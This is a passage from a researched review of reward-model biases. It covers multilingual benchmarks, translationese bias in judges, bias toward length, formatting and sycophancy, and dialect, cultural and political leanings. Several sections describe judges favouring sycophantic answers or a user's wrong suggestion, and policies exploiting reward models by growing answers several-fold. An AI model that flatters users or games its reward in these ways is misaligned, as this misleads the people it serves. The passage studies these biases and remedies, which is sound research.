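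Part of the drop comes from the type of test rather than from Chinese. Unlike RewardBench, CheemsBench tests whether a model can pick which of several reasonable answers people prefer, which is harder in any language. GPT-4o's scores in Chinese give a rough idea of how much the type of test matters. The model scored 79.8% on the Chinese part of M-REWARDBENCH, but 64.0% and 72.7% on the two parts of CheemsBench.

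Inconsistent annotators alone don't explain the low scores. A reward model that Wen and colleagues trained on their own Chinese preference data reached 85.7% and 83.2%. Its training data was collected in much the same way as the test data, which gave it an advantage, but its scores show that existing models had plenty of room to improve.

### Judges that favour machine-translated text

All these tests assume that a judge responds to the quality of an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge instead prefers translationese, the unnatural style typical of translated text. They used NLLB to translate human-written texts in high-, medium- and low-resource languages into another language and back. A generative judge then chose between the original and the back-translated version. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the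 researchers counted only the pairs where it made the same choice both times.

GPT-4o chose the machine version more often in languages with fewer resources. A stricter variant added an error to the machine version, such as a wrong answer to a reading question, so that a good judge should never choose it. The table shows how often judges still chose it. The material comes from Aya, a collection of instructions and answers, and Belebele, a set of reading exercises.

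| Material | Languages | Original judge | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the proposed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | High-resource | 9.1% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Aya | Low-resource | 27.2% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Belebele | High-resource | 8.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Belebele | Low-resource | 12.6% | 11.7% | 9.7% |

The original judge chose the faulty machine version 35% of the time in Irish and 47% in Yoruba. These are serious failures, but they don't clearly show that the judge prefers translationese, because a judge that couldn't process Yoruba and picked at random would choose the faulty version about half the time. In most languages, the "human-written" Belebele texts are human translations from English.

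Two further measurements make the bias more plausible. The judge was more likely to choose the machine version when its hidden states for that version were closer to those for English text, and when an English translation made that version easier to predict word by word. Ignorance alone would not obviously produce either pattern. But both are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot trace the bias to particular training data.

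Their correction, DIBJudge, splits the information about the answers into two branches during training. One branch feeds the judge. The other learns to recognise the two traits above, closeness to English and predictability from English, and has no part in the verdict. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

loss = L_task + β L_compress + γ L_bias + λ L_separate

L_task penalises wrong verdicts. L_compress limits how much information the judging branch can carry, which discourages it from keeping irrelevant detail. L_bias trains the other branch to capture the two traits, and L_separate penalises correlation between the branches so that the judging branch does not also learn those traits. The weights β, γ and λ set the balance between the four terms.

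The correction worked much better in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, where the problem is worst. In Irish, the error rate fell from 35% to 21%. Accuracy also improved. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4% on M-REWARDBENCH and 87.5% on MM-Eval, about two to three points above mR3-Qwen3-8B, which has the same base model and training data. NLLB produced the translations for both training and testing by default, which may inflate the result, although the researchers report that the method is not sensitive to the choice of translator. They tested only generative judges, so it is unclear whether reward models with a scoring layer share the bias.

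### The case for English preferences

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott provide the most encouraging evidence for using an English-trained reward model in other languages. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 answers to every prompt in each of the seven languages, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored them all. The reward model's base model is multilingual, but the researchers describe its preference training as English-only (the data pool it drew on was over 95% English).

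They turned the scores into preference pairs by choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and rejecting the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average. If the scores for a prompt averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 6, for example, the rejected answer would be the one nearest to −2. They then trained EuroLLM-9B on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses only the order of the two answers in each pair and adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

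The table shows the results of training on all seven languages together. The first three columns of figures come from EuroEval, a collection of tests with fixed answers. The last two show how often each of two judges preferred the DPO-trained model's answers to the original model's on open-ended prompts, after adjusting for length.

| Language | Original EuroLLM-9B | Change after imitating top-scoring answers | Change after DPO | Win rate, Qwen3.6 as judge | Win rate, Magistral as judge |
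|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | +1.3 | +1.1 | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| Dutch | 68.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| English | 56.8 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| French | 52.2 | −2.7 | +0.8 | 58.3% | 54.4% |
| German | 47.4 | −0.9 | +1.2 | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Italian | 54.3 | +5.0 | −1.3 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −2.1 | +0.9 | 57.0% | 53.0% |

DPO improved the test scores in five languages, left Dutch unchanged and lowered Italian. The gains were small, but both judges preferred the new model in every language. The new model also improved slightly in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data. For a second language model with 3 billion parameters, from Cohere's Aya family, EuroEval scores changed by at most 0.6 points, and Magistral slightly preferred the original in English and Danish.

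These results suggest that the reward model's rankings are of some use outside English. But the training pairs did not require fine judgement. In one English example, the rejected answer to a question about a drain plug switched to the subject of autonomous vehicles. Telling such an answer from the best of 64 is much easier than choosing among several good ones, which is what EuroLLM's developers needed. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring answers and trained the model to imitate them, as EuroLLM-22B's developers did, scores fell in four of the seven languages. This did not test the EuroLLM-22B procedure directly, because EuroLLM-22B learned from answers by other, mostly stronger models.

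The main experiment covers only well-resourced European languages in the Latin script, but a smaller one trained EuroLLM-9B separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. Judges preferred the DPO-trained model to the original in all four languages, by a wider margin in Galician and Welsh than in Maltese and Irish. Of the experiments in these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether such a reward model can help in Maltese, and the result is cautiously positive.

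The study's main weakness is its evaluation. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott did not directly measure how accurate the rankings were in each language, and no people judged the answers. M-REWARDBENCH, which they used to justify their choice of judges, includes none of the four low-resource languages. The reward model and the main judge both come from Qwen models, so they may make the same mistakes in Maltese. A few hundred pairs of answers ranked by Maltese speakers would test the rankings better than another automatic judge could.

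## How length, formatting and flattery affect the score

Even in English, some of the mistakes reward models make are systematic. A reward model may give a higher score for length, bullet points or flattery, regardless of the answer's quality. This matters for the kind of best-of-n selection that EuroLLM's developers used, because their candidate answers came from several language models, which can differ in how much they write and how they format it.

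### Why reward models learn surface features

A reward model learns to predict which answer the annotator chose. Any systematic difference between chosen and rejected answers helps it do this, whether or not that difference was the reason for the choice. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so annotators tend to choose them. In the English parts of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer on average.

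Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 65% of pairs, and a reward model sees only which answer is longer. It gives the longer answer d points more than the shorter one, so its average loss is:

loss = −0.65 log σ(d) − 0.35 log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.65, so d = log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The model therefore scores the longer answer about 0.62 points higher in every pair and reaches 65% pairwise accuracy using only length.

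Real reward models can also learn to score answers by how much longer they are. If the answers in every training pair differed by 100 words, a model might learn to add 0.62 points per 100 words. An answer with 500 extra words would then lead by 3.1 points, which corresponds to a 96% probability of being the better one, even though no training pair had a length difference that large. If the same model scored correct answers 2 points higher than wrong ones, a wrong answer could outscore a correct one by being about 325 words longer.

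Reward models use length as a proxy for quality because length is much easier to recognise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that compressing a lot of information into a single score preserves a simple link between length and quality better than a subtle idea such as conciseness.

### Where reward models and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. The researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in only one of these. For 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature. Because rewriting also changes other things, the model then rewrote the exaggerated answer into a new plain version, and the researchers compared the two rewritten answers. Three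 people judged each pair by majority vote.

The researchers tested four reward models trained on Skywork's first dataset, including one built on Gemma 2 27B. On average, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, while random guessing would give about 50%. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, about 41% for sycophancy and only about 13% for lists. Both the models and people strongly favoured lists, so a strong preference for a style is not necessarily a bias. These figures are fairly rough because there were only 100 pairs per feature and the pairs differed mainly in style.

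The training data explains some of the preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of Skywork's pairs and found that when only one answer used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. They describe these as human choices, but other models labelled most of that dataset, so some of the skew may come from an earlier reward model's biases.

Generative judges were more biased towards sycophantic answers than reward models were. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old models, chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

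Sycophancy does more damage when the user is wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 favoured the user's wrong answer 24% of the time. The figure was 31% for the version built on Llama, 58% for a reward model from Ai2 and 63% for an older one from OpenAssistant.

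Written instructions do not reliably keep sycophancy out of the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each behaviour its own visible weight. Its training preferences came from a Gemma model that followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model learned a positive weight for it. Adding an explicit penalty for sycophancy made the ratings depend much less on whether users said they liked or disliked the content.

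### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an English test that varies style and correctness separately. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer for most of them, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. The two answers can differ by a single word, as when the correct one explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM gave that correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

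Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). Pairing the three correct versions with the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three easy comparisons, the correct answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted. In the three normal ones, the styles match, and in the three hard ones, the wrong answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted. A model that ignored style would do equally well on all three groups.

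| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model that sees only style and always favours the richer one | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B, first version | 89.6 | 75.4 | 50.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B, first version | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct (Upstage), an implicit reward model | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained on HelpSteer3's English pairs | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 |
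| Llama 3.3 70B trained on HelpSteer3's multilingual pairs | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained on both | 89.4 | 84.3 | 71.9 |

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that EuroLLM's developers may have used favours more elaborate answers and did no better than guessing on hard comparisons. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the correct answer is the plainer one.

### English and multilingual training pairs

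NVIDIA trained one of the HelpSteer3 models in the table on the dataset's English subsets (general questions, science and code) and the other on its multilingual subset, which covers 13 languages. The two score almost equally on normal comparisons, so they seem about equally good at recognising a correct answer when style gives no help. The English-trained model gains more when style favours the correct answer and loses more when style favours the wrong one.

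Length accounts for most of the difference. When both answers were concise, the English-trained model picked the correct one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual-trained model 84.7%. When the wrong answer became detailed, these figures fell to 59.8% and 78.3%. When both answers were detailed, adding markdown to the wrong one lowered the English-trained model's accuracy by 7.5 points and the multilingual-trained model's by 4.0.

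NVIDIA links this to the training data, since preferred answers in the multilingual subset were only 3.6% longer than rejected ones. This explanation fits the length results but not the markdown results. Preferred multilingual answers had 3.6 times as many headings as rejected ones, a larger ratio than in any English subset, yet markdown had less effect on the scores of the model trained on them.

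These results do not establish that multilingual data removes style bias. A different company recruited the multilingual annotators, and the multilingual subset is only about a quarter of the size of the English ones combined. Some of the prompts also came from a different source, but this probably matters less, because the code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones and a model trained only on code scored just 52.2% on hard comparisons. Combining all the subsets removed nearly all the advantage. On JudgeBench, another test of whether a model can identify correct answers, the English-trained model scored 73.7% and the multilingual one 69.4%. Both benchmarks are in English, so the experiment does not show whether either model would score a long, wrong answer in Korean above a correct one.

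### Identity statements, answer order and self-preference

Even one irrelevant sentence can change a reward model's choice. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit comments, treating the comment with more upvotes as the better answer. They then added short statements of identity to the start of comments. A model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice favoured a comment that began "I am a woman" over the same comment without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and over the same comment beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse comment in each pair lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, from about 79%, and adding "I am black" lowered it by 15 points.

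Kumar and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the preference data. The base models they tried had different preferences before training, but all favoured much the same statements after training on the Reddit data. On a dataset of answers written by a language model, reward models tended to favour answers without any statement. The test is artificial, since a chatbot would rarely introduce itself as a woman, but it shows how much a sentence irrelevant to the advice can affect the score.

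Generative judges that compare two answers are also sensitive to the order of the answers, which cannot affect a reward model that scores each answer separately. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. The share of pairs on which a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

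The order of the answers may matter more outside English. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested three model families as judges of answers about images and found a larger position bias in other languages for all three. The measure rose from 11.0 in English to 14.4 in other languages for Qwen3-VL, from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma 3 and from 15.8 to 31.2 for InternVL 3.5. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models generally. One Qwen3 model was almost unaffected by position in English but fluctuated noticeably in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

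*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve generative judges with human annotators in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. The judges tended to favour the first answer, and ten of the twelve chose the longer answer more often than people did. The study also found self-preference in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with answers from its own model family, mostly in ratings of naturalness and overall quality. These biases varied in size by language, but the six languages other than English had at most 20 prompts each, so the differences between them are uncertain.

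Reward models with a scoring layer have a weaker form of the same problem. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models and compared this with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the style of particular language models. This is enough to affect close comparisons between answers from different models, but probably not enough to decide most comparisons.

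### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

In the invented example, annotators preferred the longer answer only 65% of the time. A language model trained on the resulting scores may write the longer answer almost every time. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original language model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result under this penalty:

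new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model is equally likely to write a short answer and a long one that is no better. The long answer scores 0.62 points higher, so the new model is about 490 (e^6.2) times as likely to write it as the short one, and writes it 99.8% of the time. Best-of-n selection has a similar effect, and would always keep the longest of the n answers if scores depended only on length.

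NVIDIA saw this kind of growth with one of the two reward models it used to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. With the English-trained reward model, the average MT-Bench answer grew from 1,828 to 6,920 characters and from 0.7 to 6.6 headings. On two other tests, answers became about 240% longer. The preferred answers in the training data had been at most 19% longer than the rejected ones. With the multilingual-trained reward model, average length changed by less than 5%.

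It is unclear whether the longer answers were worse. They scored much higher on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests (87.0, against 69.8 with the multilingual-trained reward model and 62.4 before training). NVIDIA suggests that beginners may like the extra explanation and that other readers can skip it. But generative judges marked these tests, and they often favour length themselves, so human readers would have been a better check.

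Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger reward models and more training data made over-optimisation less likely. Neither would remove a length bias that runs through the whole dataset, because a model trained on more pairs with the same 65% skew would only learn the bias more precisely.

### How well the remedies work

The obvious remedy is to balance the preference data, which for a multilingual model has to be done within each language. If annotators chose the longer answer in half of all pairs, the invented model would learn a difference of zero. But if the longer answer won 65% of English pairs and 35% of Korean ones, a model that recognised the language could learn to reward length in English and penalise it in Korean.

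Curated data can also overcorrect a preference for length. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one that was either concise or padded to about 480 words. The old OpenAssistant model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded.

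Counterfactual pairs give a developer more control. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by 3.8 points for sycophancy and 4.7 for lists. One likely reason is that the added feature always appeared in the worse answer, which teaches a model to penalise lists rather than ignore them.

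Kumar and colleagues avoided that problem. They made three extra copies of each training pair, put randomly chosen identity statements in front of both answers and left the label unchanged. After this training, the statements had much less effect on accuracy, and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same. Training on statements about race also gave some protection against statements about gender.

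Developers can also correct a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states for verbose and concise answers as the direction that represents length, and removed that component from every hidden state before scoring. This reduced length bias and the penalty for expressing uncertainty, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The method did not work for sycophancy, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as those who were wrong.

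*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the weights of the scoring layer and chooses which biases to correct for each new dataset. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for the better of two retraining methods. These figures are not comparable with the table above, because RM-Mistral-7B scores 44.6% here before correction but 34.9% in the original RM-Bench results. The researchers also collected human votes that went against the more attractive style. Agreement with these votes rose from about 33% to 51%, so the corrected models still favoured the more attractive style in almost half of these cases.

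Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model became more confident and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. The penalty probably discouraged cautious phrases because they add tokens.

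An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this, because the damage appeared only in the answers the model wrote after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough published evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

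Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. If every member learned from data in which the longer answer won 65% of the time, averaging their scores would preserve the bias toward length. This is a risk because many leading models are related. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the five best judges matched human verdicts 68.2% of the time, slightly less than the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 68.8%.

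That vote and DIBJudge are among the few remedies that researchers have tested outside English, though Zhang and colleagues trained DIBJudge to resist translationese rather than length or flattery. Bharadwaj, Kumar, Fein, Lamparth and their colleagues all relied on English material, and BiasReducer learned its corrections from Skywork's English pairs. Some of these methods would need changes for other languages. For example, a penalty per token would take more points from a Hebrew answer than from its English translation, which usually has fewer tokens. Developers could instead compare an answer's length with that of typical answers in the same language. They could also make RM-Bench's three styles in Estonian or Maltese if native speakers checked that the rewriting had not changed the facts.

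## Whose values, dialects and cultures a reward model favours

It is harder to say when a reward model is wrong to favour one group's dialect or opinions than when it is wrong to favour longer answers. Few people want an answer to be longer for its own sake, but "unbiased" can mean several things when applied to dialects or opinions.

### What "unbiased" can mean

Treating groups equally can mean being equally accurate, so that the reward model picks the better answer as often for one group's text as for another's. It can also mean giving equal scores to equal content, so that rewording an answer in a different dialect does not change its score. The language-dependent score shift violates this second kind of equality.

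A reward model can meet either standard, equal average scores or equal pairwise accuracy across dialects, and fail the other. Taking two points off every answer in one dialect would lower that dialect's average but not change how accurately the model ranks answers within it. If the model instead scored that dialect's answers at random around the same average as other dialects, the averages would match but its pairwise accuracy in that dialect would be 50%.

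"Unbiased" can also mean neutral between contested values, but there is no agreed standard for this kind of neutrality. Given one answer that supports the death penalty and one that opposes it, a reward model could score them equally, follow majority opinion in the user's country, or favour the better-argued answer. People could defend each of these methods as neutral, yet the methods give different scores. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers cannot avoid the problem by staying silent, because inaction can also favour a side.

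*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible for any institution. A developer might collect labels by a fair procedure and have no wish to favour anyone, but the finished system could still shift public opinion. Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and the paper lists eight techniques for approximating it, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and offering a range of systems with different leanings.

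Researchers can therefore measure which values, dialects and cultures a reward model favours, but someone has to choose a standard before calling that preference a defect.

### Values inherited from the base model

Some of these leanings come from the base model. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

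Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten public reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. The ten include ArmoRM, which labelled most of Skywork's first dataset, and both versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model. Scoring every token for many prompts takes a lot of compute, so the main test used only words from two dictionaries developed by psychologists. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

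One dictionary lists words of agency, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and words of communion, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, so the models were responding to the question and not just to familiar words. The difference was of medium size. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

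The other dictionary covers five moral concerns. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so the rankings are weak evidence that the models favour what those words describe.

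The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. Simply dividing one model's probability for a word by the other's would exaggerate differences on nonsense tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted the logarithm of that ratio by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability a Gemma model gives a token and q is the probability a Llama model gives it. If p is 60% and q is 20%, the score is −0.44. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a million, the log ratio is 13.8, but the score is only about 0.000007. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The agency–communion difference also appeared in the small Gemma and Llama models before any instruction training.

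Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data removes the difference by training their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. They also trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. Larger samples left a smaller difference, and it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of it.

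A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B was harder to change. It favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap remained after training on the largest sample. Two published reward models from another group, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, also still differed strikingly from each other after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But their developers used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to write, and that method may also preserve its preferences.

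These experiments are good evidence that the base model matters, but they don't show how much it matters in use. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that very short answers limit which questions they can ask, although earlier tests with answers of up to nine tokens gave similar results. They studied three families of base models, and their training runs used only small models. They also did not train language models with these reward models to see whether the finished chatbots differed.

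Skywork trained its 27-billion-parameter model on fewer than 100,000 pairs, so the model probably kept some of Gemma's preference for communion, which would have influenced EuroLLM's choice of training answers. This would matter more for advice about a family quarrel than for a mathematics problem.

### Cultural knowledge in ten languages

A reward model also needs to account for what is true or polite in different places. Zhang and colleagues built CARB to test this, with 8,576 prompts in ten languages on everyday cultural knowledge, values, idioms and safety. They drew on sources such as the Cultural Atlas, the World Values Survey and collections of idioms. GPT-4o turned some of this material into questions and translated prompts, and human annotators corrected the results.

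As in most of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. Strong language models wrote the right answers using the relevant cultural reference. The wrong answers came from language models given a reference that did not match the question. Three annotators checked 200 items for each culture and agreed on more than 80%.

The table shows five of the ten highest-scoring models when the study appeared in September 2025. Stronger language models are now available.

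| Model | Type | English | German | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Generative judge | 71.5 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative judge | 71.5 | 85.3 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative judge | 66.8 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 74.7 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B, first version | Scoring layer | 75.9 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
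| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scoring layer | 77.5 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

Generative judges took seven of the top ten places, but reward models with a scoring layer did better in English, partly because the judges had trouble with English idioms when several answers were good. The questions differ between cultures, so higher scores in German than in English don't show that the models have better knowledge of Germany.

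In CARB, values were the hardest category and safety the easiest. The values questions rely on surveys, which can show what most people in a country think but not which opinion a chatbot should favour. CARB also treats each language as one culture, so Spain and Mexico share a score, as do Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

CARB predicted training results better than M-REWARDBENCH. Zhang and colleagues trained an early version of Tülu 3 8B with each of 17 reward models and tested it on three multilingual cultural tasks. Differences in CARB accuracy accounted for over 60% of the variation in the results, compared with under 10% for M-REWARDBENCH. However, GPT-4o graded two of the tasks and also helped write CARB, so the benchmark and the grades may reflect some of the same GPT-4o biases.

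To see what the scores depended on, the researchers changed correct answers in several ways. Some changes altered the cultural content, and others only removed the name of the culture, rephrased the text or translated it. The best reward models' scores shifted most when the content changed, while weaker models' scores shifted more with the superficial changes.

One example in this test treats an answer about Chinese collectivism as correct and a version about Chinese individualism as wrong. A reward model that had learned only the stereotype would get this example right, so a high score does not necessarily show a subtle understanding of China.

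Scores also changed when the researchers translated only the answers. The better reward models were more consistent overall, but every model's scores changed a lot in some prompt languages.

Think-as-Locals, the remedy proposed with CARB, trains a generative judge to write down the criteria a local person might use before it chooses an answer. It raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. Most of this gain probably came from the training data, because retraining an existing judge, RM-R1, on the same data raised its score from 54.6% to 75.5%. Almost half of that data had been set aside while CARB was being built, so both judges had trained on questions similar to those in the test.

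### African American Language

Comparing dialects within one language allows a cleaner test, because the topic and culture of the question can stay the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared mainstream American English with African American Language, which many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They removed programming questions from RewardBench, leaving 1,843 preference pairs, and then used software with rules for grammar and pronunciation to convert the prompts and answers into African American Language.

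All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the converted text. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but when the question was converted to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favoured an answer that supplied a number.

The evidence is less clear on whether the models score mainstream English and African American Language equally. All 17 models scored the mainstream version of the converted answers higher, often by a wide margin. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

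Neither dataset is ideal. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of the dialect rated the conversion method highly for preserving meaning but gave it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so reward models may have penalised unnatural wording rather than the dialect. The human-written texts were mostly tweets, which the researchers had to score without a prompt.

The models also scored answers in mainstream English higher when the prompt was in African American Language, which would train a chatbot not to reply in the user's dialect. Not all speakers would object, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Equal accuracy therefore seems a better goal than equal scores. A chatbot should understand questions equally well in either dialect, but users may disagree about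 how it should reply.

In a later study, *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that reward models scored single tokens found only in the dialect above tokens found only in standard American English. However, full reasoning texts scored lower when written in the dialect, by amounts that depended on the task and the model. This supports the view that reward models do not simply penalise the dialect.

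Elle also studied the language models from which developers build reward models. Making nine of them read text one character at a time did not systematically reduce the accuracy gap between dialects. The way they split words into tokens is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and changing it would probably not fix the problem.

### Political statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested three public reward models for political lean. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in length and style. All three models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The larger models showed a larger lean, but they also had different training data.

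The researchers then trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of base model and four datasets of facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured the left-leaning statements. The datasets contained very little politics, and the researchers had removed what they found. A simple model based only on short word sequences did not reproduce the pattern on three of the datasets, so writing style probably wasn't the main reason either.

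The public reward models favoured left-leaning statements most strongly on climate change and animal rights, but slightly favoured right-leaning ones on taxation.

The climate result shows why a lean is hard to interpret. If an accurate statement about global warming sounds left-leaning in the United States, a reward model that scores it higher may be rewarding accuracy. That would not explain a lean on animal rights, where people disagree mainly about values. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasive statements for one side. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. Christian and colleagues' results make the base model a plausible source, though they tested different values.

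*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), the closest thing to a later replication, tested seven reward models, including two of the three that Fulay and colleagues had used. It had them score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores to probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. The match was closest for people from the American South and people with less formal education, and weakest for certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views. One would not expect this pattern from a simple lean to the left.

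The models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. But some of the apparent agreement between models and groups may reflect small differences between scores rather than shared opinions. A reward model that gave nearly the same score to every option would produce nearly equal probabilities, so it would appear to match any group whose opinions were evenly divided.

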